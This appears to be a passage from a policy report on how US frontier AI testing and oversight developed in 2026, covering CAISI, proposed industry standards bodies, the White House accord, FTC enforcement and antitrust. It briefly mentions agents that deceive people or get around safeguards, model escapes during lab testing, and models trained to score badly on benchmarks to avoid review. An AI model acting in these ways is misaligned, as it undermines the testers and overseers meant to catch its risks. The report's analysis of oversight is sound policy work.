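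H.R. 9363, a bill to make CAISI permanent, would give it $20 million a year. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in the summer of 2026. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI would need closer to $100 million and offered an amendment for that amount, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what CAISI would need. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreeing that CAISI needed more resources. He told Obernolte's committee that the right experts could easily earn more in private companies and that the government should attract them for limited tours of duty.

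Three people ran CAISI in 2026. Collin Burns held the post for only days in April. The White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over that month and resigned about three months later. Since then Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been acting director of CAISI. Burns's removal points to a lasting difficulty in hiring, because most people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that make them, and excluding them leaves the government few candidates.

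CAISI has moved closer to the White House. In October The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move there and report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarised the report. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

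Supporters of the change say it could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury a finding that embarrassed a favoured company. Neither has been shown to have happened, but the White House already directs some of what NIST writes. In the AI Action Plan, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI risk framework. The Texas safe harbour follows the latest version of that framework, so such an instruction can also change what a company must do to qualify for protection under Texas law.

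CAISI's position is also uncertain because companies have other testers to choose from. The leading developers promote independent evaluation firms, but they control those firms' access and can dismiss them. An industry standards body proposed in 2026 may also take on part of the government's testing role. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what government testing is for if companies are also encouraged to test themselves or hire someone else to do it.

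Publishing CAISI's results would be one answer, since a developer has little reason to publish a test that makes its own model look bad. CAISI used to release some. The reports NIST listed in March 2026 were on DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, and the Action Plan had asked specifically for evaluations of Chinese models. Later that year CAISI stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing research. The ten incident practices came out during this period, so the halt did not extend to advice. But checking whether CAISI's testing methods work requires seeing them applied to real models, and most of its 40 or more evaluations are not public.

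## The industry standards body proposed in 2026

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a new American body to test frontier models before release. He modelled it on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. AI companies would pay most of the cost, so the body could have far more money than CAISI, and the federal government would oversee it. By late September the plan had stalled in the White House, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to set up their own standards body without government oversight.

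### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies already had one joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023 and pledged to share best practices with each other, lawmakers and researchers, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). In their joint statement, they also promised research that would make independent, standardised evaluations possible. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

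In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum chose its first director and its founders created a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The Forum also released its first working-group paper, on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Since then it has published briefs and technical reports on how to run evaluations, protect model weights, set risk thresholds and use outside assessors. Its members employ many of the people who do this work, so the reports are a good guide to what the leading developers think is feasible. But the Forum does not inspect its members, and a company that ignores a report faces no penalty.

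Voluntary pledges have also proved easy to loosen. A Future of Life Institute study in July 2026 found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its grades reflect its own view of what a responsible company should do. The Forum has never graded its members, so the public has no Forum grades to compare with the institute's.

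### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis argued that commercial and geopolitical competition was driving AI forward faster than anyone could understand it. He proposed that the United States create a standards body under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to pay leading specialists and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests.

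The body would choose a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". A developer with such a model would become a "Frontier Lab", and the body would encourage it to publish technical details, vet key staff, protect its systems and spend enough on safety research. The developer would share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test whether models help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to look for signs that an agent deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

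Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis expected this step to "quickly follow" but did not say who would decide whether the tests were effective. A private body cannot bar a product from the American market by itself, so Congress would probably have to pass a law. President Trump's June order on early access to AI models, which also uses a 30-day limit, expressly avoids compulsory licensing.

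Defining the frontier by benchmarks would change which models the rules cover. California and the EU count the arithmetic operations used in training, so a developer can work out before training whether the rules will apply. A benchmark would also catch a model that became dangerous with little training compute, and would leave out one that used a lot of compute but performed poorly. But nobody can benchmark an unfinished model, so the developer could train it and start using it internally before the body had classified it. A company that wanted to avoid review could also train a model to do badly on the benchmark.

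Hassabis addressed some of the problems that make AI tests hard to standardise. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and drop those that had become too easy. It would write them with the developers at first, and later gain the skill to write secret tests that developers could not train on. The early tests would therefore be the weakest, and they would have to show that the method was ready to become compulsory.

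The proposal covers models from any country, including those anyone can download, which the White House framework of August 2026 reportedly left out. Developers of less capable models would be exempt. A review in the 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent the escapes of summer 2026, which happened while companies were testing their models. Hassabis suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough, although competition law may forbid such an agreement.

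### Amodei's aviation regulator

A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for stronger rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which American manufacturers cannot sell until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. Under his proposal, models above a computing threshold would have to undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. Amodei wanted the law to limit this power to the four risks and guard against political favouritism.

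The two proposals have more in common than the comparison with aviation suggests. Amodei was willing to let either a government agency run the tests or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. Hassabis also wanted outside testing to become compulsory in the end. They disagree mainly over who can stop a release, and when. Under Amodei's plan the government has that power from the start, but under Hassabis's plan nobody has it until there is enough confidence in the tests.

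The aviation regulator also relies partly on industry. It lets manufacturers authorise some of their own employees to check designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to do all the work. After two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators criticised how it had supervised this arrangement at Boeing. An AI agency would probably face a worse shortage of engineers.

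David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, rejected Amodei's plan. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks compared the agency to the state offices that issue American driving licences, which are known for their queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while Chinese developers carried on without the same constraints. The concern about queues would also apply to Hassabis's body once its tests became compulsory. A 30-day limit helps only if there are enough testers to meet it. The Pentagon's certification programme, for example, had 92 assessment firms for 118,000 companies.

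### How brokers police themselves

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. In 1938, Congress allowed brokers to regulate themselves through such organisations so that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator, would not have to police thousands of small firms directly. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm.

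Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, and more than 3,000 do. When FINRA wants to change a rule, it files the draft with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Minor changes can take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself. Brokers therefore supply much of the expertise, while the SEC, a public agency, has final authority over the rules.

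FINRA inspects its members, demands their records, and can fine, suspend or expel them. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine at the time, and ordered the company to pay customers about $13 million. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Expulsion is the most serious penalty because an expelled firm can no longer deal with the public.

Members pay for all this through fees that depend on their revenue, staff and trading. The fees bring in over $1 billion a year, and a firm that dislikes an inspector cannot stop paying. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, points out that governors who represent the public must also outnumber those from industry. Critics still worry that public governors may develop their own conflicts of interest and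 gradually shift the board towards the firms.

The system has failed badly at times. For years Bernard Madoff ran one of the largest frauds in history from a company whose brokerage belonged to FINRA and its predecessor. FINRA had authority over the brokerage but not over the investment advice business where Madoff committed the fraud. The SEC had authority over that business and also missed the fraud. Similarly, a body that reviewed AI models only before release would not see what a company did with a model inside its own laboratory.

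American courts have also limited what a private regulator can do alone. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. By the same reasoning, an AI standards body that could keep a model off the market would need a public agency above it with the staff to review its decisions. Hassabis did not name one. CAISI would be the natural choice, but it would need a much larger budget.

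### The White House plan

The administration took up the idea quickly. On 17 July, three days after Hassabis's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Officials even drafted an executive order.

All accounts of what happened next rely on one report, which the news site The Information published on 24 September and based on unnamed sources, but they emphasise different causes. On the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that the plan stalled after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly objected to it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to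 a lack of support inside the administration. Both can be true, since public opposition from two such powerful companies would have made the order harder for officials to defend.

Neither company's position is surprising. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every large AI developer and would lose business if they trained models more slowly. Meta had already refused to sign the European code. In September Zuckerberg argued that AI laboratories have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). AT&T had made much the same argument about telephone networks. AI customers can switch suppliers more easily than emergency call centres could, but competition for customers would do little to protect the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease, who may never have bought anything from the company whose model helped the attacker.

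Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* (2026) reports that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to find agreement within the industry before the government became involved. This was hard to do because the best-known opponents were part of the industry. Neither the FCC nor the chairs of the European code waited for every company to agree.

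### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a joint standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body.

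The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) gave details nine days later. The companies tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would operate without government oversight, although some company representatives hoped for a relationship with the government later.

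The reports describe four tasks. SAFA would:

- support outside organisations that test models before release;
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spell out what the companies' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice;
- set the qualifications that independent auditors need.

The third task could be the most useful. Each company now sets its own thresholds for stronger safeguards. A common text could let outsiders compare them, which is difficult even for the EU's AI Office. It could also make a company less tempted to lower its safeguards when a rival does. But three competitors may settle on the least demanding version, because the company with the weakest commitments has the most to lose from a stricter one.

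The working group had not agreed whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and wanted SAFA to run additional evaluations. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, according to the Associated Press. If SAFA paid and equipped its testers better than CAISI does, however, it might hire away CAISI's few specialists, and Congress might see less reason to fund a public centre.

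The working group looked for leaders from both parties. Its list for chief executive included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. The shortlist for chair included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI foundation's board, were possible scientific advisers. The companies had not yet approached some of these people. Barnes and Christiano know the subject as well as anyone, but Christiano's seat on that board shows how hard it is to find an expert without ties to the companies.

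| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost every firm that trades for the public | Voluntary at first; later, frontier models must pass to enter the US market | Undecided |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC | Federal oversight, but no named agency | No government body |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None at first; later, no release in the United States | Not set out |
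| Money | Compulsory fees from more than 3,000 firms | Mostly from industry | Not reported |
| Board | Public governors in the majority | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not settled |

The companies based SAFA on FINRA, but the plan as reported lacks the features that give FINRA its power. A broker that leaves FINRA loses its business, whereas an AI company that left SAFA could go on selling the same models. SAFA would also have very few members. If three companies funded it equally, any one of them could cut the budget by a third by leaving, so SAFA's inspectors would have a reason to avoid offending any of them. FINRA does not depend this heavily on any single firm.

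SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The working group did not expect Meta and many developers of open models to be in the first round, but the standards could apply to their models later if the models became capable enough. Some in the industry fear that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers would struggle to take part in writing the rules, though Hassabis had reserved seats for them on the board.

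If SAFA required monitoring after release, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could comply for their main products, but open-model developers could not. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and correct a serious weakness for every customer at once. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it or see how people use the old one. The European container standard similarly favoured the road and rail firms that wrote it. The monitoring requirement could still be justified, because an open model is harder to control once it is public. But when a rule both reduces risk and shuts out competitors, someone who does not compete with them should judge it.

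According to 李's account of The Information's report, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a broader doubt, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution that may not solve the underlying problem. Three of the four founders of the three-year-old Forum are now planning a second body. SAFA would at least have more specific tasks, including one that affects who may audit them.

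SAFA does not appear to have opened by early December 2026, and Stan notes that its enforcement powers were still undefined when the plan became public. Under a White House accord, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They may therefore have to choose auditors before SAFA has defined what an auditor needs to know.

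Two of the people behind the idea have kept pressing for something larger. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Hassabis, who stopped running Google's AI work in August and became Google DeepMind's chair, has called for international standards. At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a new law. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the principles would have agencies or licensed organisations test models, and would let regulators block a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. These powers, which SAFA lacks, would close the gap left by reviews that start shortly before release.

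### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation without penalties, and researchers measured the results. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, American chemical companies lost public trust and feared new laws. In 1988 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and other subjects, and required its members to take part. For many years companies judged their own progress, and the association did not enforce the codes with penalties.

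Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Since 1987, American law had required factories above a certain size to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. King and Lenox used these reports to follow about 3,600 factories, belonging to some 1,500 firms, until 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each factory's releases with what they would expect from its size and industry, so a large refinery did not look worse than a small paint factory merely because it was large.

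King and Lenox then asked which companies joined and whether members improved faster than non-members. Larger and better-known firms were more likely to join, as were firms that polluted more than others in their line of business. Members did not improve faster, and King and Lenox found evidence that they improved more slowly. This is probably because the programme's good reputation helped every member, including those that did little, and nobody expelled the laggards.

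Members and non-members may have differed in ways the data did not capture, so the slower improvement could have had another cause. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) partly corrected for this by accounting for firms' reasons for joining, and their result was even less favourable. Members' factories released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable factories outside the programme. But the same two researchers found that membership substantially reduced accidents. An explosion costs the company a great deal, whereas pollution mostly harms the people downwind, so companies probably had more reason to follow the codes on plant safety.

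Compliance with an AI standards body may divide in the same way. A developer suffers directly when someone steals its model or when its agents make headlines by attacking another company, so it may follow shared advice on security and containment without much compulsion. It has less to lose from a small chance that a customer will use its model to make a weapon, and the standards body would need penalties most for advice on that kind of risk.

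The chemical studies also depended on reports that the law required from both members and non-members. AI companies now send some incident reports to California and the EU, but the public sees few of the details, and nobody has a decade of comparable records. A researcher studying in 2030 whether SAFA's members had become safer would have much less data than King and Lenox had.

### The nuclear operators' institute

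The nuclear power industry is the usual counter-example. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities visit each plant about every two years, watch the operators and grade the plant from 1 to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, but it shows chief executives how their plants compare with everyone else's.

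INPO had strong outside help. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, keeps its own inspectors at the plants and can shut a plant down. The industry's insurance company requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets their premiums. A utility that ignored a bad grade would pay more for insurance and might soon hear from the NRC.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much this help mattered. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little in response. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to close. INPO then told the company that its recovery plans were inadequate, and early in 1988 its top executives left. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, argues that the institute's influence over reluctant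 utilities depended on the regulator in the background.

The plants became more reliable. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had less than one. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so we can't attribute all of this improvement to INPO.

Rees's title, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the nuclear industry's other advantage. After Three Mile Island, utilities believed that another serious accident could close all their reactors, so each had a reason to care how the others ran theirs. AI companies may feel something similar. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. But in the 1980s most utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers, whereas AI companies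 sell competing products to the same buyers.

This makes INPO's visits by engineers from other companies hard to copy. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, proposed in September that competing laboratories test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate. The testers would have the right skills and no reason to be lenient. But they would also see a rival's unreleased product and might find fault with it to delay the launch. Independent evaluators avoid that problem but do not have the same experience of running a laboratory.

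### Paying for the rules separately

The Council on Foreign Relations article examines the FINRA idea more closely than either company proposal does. Nguyen was previously the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a body like FINRA could work, but think its success depends on the answers to five questions that the proposals leave open.

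The first concern is independence, because companies would pay for the body that judges them. Credit-rating agencies, which were similarly paid by the issuers of the bonds they rated, lost public trust in 2008. Another concern is national security, which FINRA has not had to deal with because its inspections never produced knowledge that an enemy could turn into a weapon. An AI testing body would hold such knowledge and have early access to every leading model, so foreign spies would try hard to get in.

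The third question is legitimacy. Governments in Europe and Asia may not accept standards from an American body funded by American companies, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy. The fourth is access and talent. Companies now decide what outsiders may examine in each release, and they employ most of the people able to examine it. The last is measurement, since there is no settled way yet to test a frontier model.

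Their main remedy is to separate three kinds of work and pay for each differently:

| Work | Who pays or carries it out |
|---|---|
| Specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean | Only money from outside the AI industry |
| Shared testing tools | AI companies, through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which already runs common benchmarks |
| Evaluations of particular models | Institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND working with a civil rights group |

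Companies would then help pay for the equipment but not for setting the pass mark. This addresses a problem that FINRA's board rules do not solve. A majority of public governors can vote down a bad rule, but the staff who draft the rules still depend on the industry's fees. A company that wanted to weaken a specification would also have to argue for the change openly instead of asking a body that it pays.

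Under the other proposals, companies would commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that none could quietly withdraw one and keep the credit for the other. The body would publish its overall ratings, give detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and classify dangerous technical details. It would agree on these categories in advance, because officials might be tempted to classify everything after the first alarming result. It would describe its early findings as provisional. It would certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring, since a certificate for a single model soon goes out of date. Like Europe's first harmonised AI standard, such a certificate would not show that any particular model was safe.

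Separate funding would not make the specifications fully independent. The people who know enough to write them mostly work for the companies, used to work for them, or hope to. The writers also need to hear from testers about which specifications fail in practice, so the two groups cannot be completely separated. Governments are the most obvious source of funding, because some of the philanthropists who fund AI safety research have invested in AI companies.

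## The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, five days after The Information published details of the planned Standards Authority, President Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology executives for lunch at the White House. The leaders of six companies signed a one-page agreement there. Each company agreed to monitor its own models, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee follow up any problems. The agreement has no legal weight, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, but Trump called it "morally binding".

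The congressional elections were five weeks away. In a Quinnipiac poll that Eastland cites, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. Trump still opposed federal legislation, and the accord gave him a way to respond without it.

### What the companies signed

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the text in thezvi's *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*. It lists four layers of control:

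1. The company monitors its models during training and after release. It checks what they can do in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and whether they behave as intended. It also makes sure that they do not hack or enter other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
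4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Because the monitoring starts during training, the accord applies inside the laboratory, where the escapes of summer 2026 happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed such incidents before signing. The accord does not define a frontier model or specify how good a control must be to count as "robust". A company does not have to delay a release if its auditor finds a fault. It also does not have to publish the audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

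Two sentences near the end may matter more than the four layers. In one, the companies promise that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The other acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Together they make six competitors an informal drafting group for rules that could later bind everyone. The accord does not provide for a charter, public meetings or members from outside the industry, all of which the telephone council has.

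AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion article, argues that the companies signed to gain an advantage over smaller developers if Congress copies the accord into law. The companies would already have written the rules and complied with them, while smaller developers would have to pay to catch up. The accord's four layers are probably too general to shut out many rivals. The standards the companies have yet to write could do so more easily, for example by requiring monitoring that developers of open models cannot carry out.

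### Who signed, and who did not

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Meta, Nvidia and xAI had opposed the planned Standards Authority, according to Mowshowitz. The accord was easier for them to accept because it leaves each company in charge of its own controls.

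Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not visibly sign. Mowshowitz could not tell whether they had declined or had not been asked. No developer from outside the United States signed.

### The dates agreed in December

On 4 October Trump created an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. It was to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which puts the report at about the beginning of February 2027. The group met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House then published the first dates:

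| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

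The word "aim" in the last row comes from the White House's statement, which CNA quotes.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. The companies will set their own timetable for the technical controls, and none of the dates applies to their meetings on shared standards. An auditor hired on 31 December could hardly complete an assessment within a month, so a board committee will probably have to rely on the company's own staff at its first review.

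Each company also chooses its own auditor, which does not need a government licence. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that the companies agreed to place outside experts inside their development work, with the power to raise the alarm. But the accord's text commits each company only to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had separately promised to let evaluators work inside the company, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

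### How a voluntary promise can be enforced

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can act against a company that misleads its customers, even if no law required the company to make the promise it broke. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, explained in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that once a company publicly commits to a measure, the FTC can treat a failure to follow through as a deceptive practice.

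The FTC must show that the company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their choices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it typically obtains an order that lasts for years and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Penalties can therefore come years after the first deception, which is a long delay in AI. For example, in 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then letting others see it. Facebook accepted an order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken that order.

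The accord's wording would make a legal case difficult. It says the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies at the US Treasury, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove them false. The promise to hold regular meetings does use "will". The closing sentence is somewhat firmer, because it says the companies are committed to the controls and audits whether or not the law requires them.

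The December dates help the FTC more, because an official can easily establish whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December, but not whether its controls are robust. The FTC would still need to show that customers cared. It could plausibly do so for a bank that bought an AI service partly because of its safety controls, but less plausibly for a chatbot user who has never heard of the accord.

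The law on deception also gives companies a reason to promise little. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, so they cannot break it, and a signatory can reduce its legal risk by keeping its roadmap vague.

It is uncertain whether the FTC would use its power to enforce the accord. In the week of the signing, it opened a broad investigation into AI companies, covering possible deception and risks to consumers after the summer's incidents, according to Marketplace's *President Trump and industry leaders agree to voluntary AI safety accord* (2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to supervise the accord as a vice chair of the group that agreed the dates with the companies. He has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). When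 Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws. California can also seek a civil penalty from a developer that ignores the four layers after writing them into the safety framework it must publish there. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, suggests that courts in private lawsuits might come to treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, even for companies that never signed it.

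### When rivals agree on safety

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose ethics code banned competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The court held that the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

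The government has also suspected companies of using cooperation on safety to avoid spending money on it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint programme on exhaust pollution to delay equipment that would reduce it. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. If six developers adopt the same method for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, each can still release whatever it likes, and customers can compare the results. A court would probably weigh the benefits of the agreement against any harm to competition. If the six agree not to release a new model for three months, they limit what customers can buy, and a court would be much more hostile. A shared list of safeguards that every model needs before release is harder to judge, because adding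 safeguards takes time and money.

On 18 September, eleven days before the accord, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They point to 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow down together and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

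The plaintiffs will have to show that an agreement existed. The three executives who praised a rival's essay did not necessarily promise anything, and Altman's reply mainly welcomed consistent federal safety requirements. They will also have to show that the agreement harmed them.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman thought companies could start work without one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would support an exemption for such powerful companies.

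The accord's sentence about regular meetings may partly serve as an antitrust waiver. Mowshowitz calls it close to one in practice, since this administration is unlikely to prosecute companies for holding discussions that the president endorsed. Martin is more cautious but thinks companies could plausibly read it as a sign that federal enforcers would tolerate the meetings. But the president cannot change a statute by signing a one-page agreement. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval did not give immunity to oil companies that had coordinated their purchases of petrol. Private plaintiffs, who can claim triple damages, could still sue over the meetings, and so could states or a later administration.

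The accord does not mention slowing down, so meetings that kept to its text would avoid the riskiest subject. Since 2004, Congress has also limited the liability of standards organisations to ordinary damages for their standards work if they notify the government and follow open, balanced procedures, though the companies taking part do not share that protection. The planned Standards Authority would have a better chance of qualifying if it admitted its critics.

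### The pledges of 2023

The Biden administration had taken a similar approach. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and eight more joined that September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Apple joined in 2024. Of the six companies that signed Trump's accord, only xAI had not signed the earlier commitments.

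| | 2023 pledges | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15, later 16 | 6 |
| Outside checks | Testing of models before release | Assessment of the company's controls |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Included | Not mentioned |
| Public reports on what models can do | Included | Not mentioned |
| Oversight by the board | Not included | Included |
| Dates | None | None at first, some added in December |

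In 2023, the companies also pledged to join a forum to develop shared safety standards, and five days later four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum. So the industry had already promised to hold the kind of meetings that the accord calls for.

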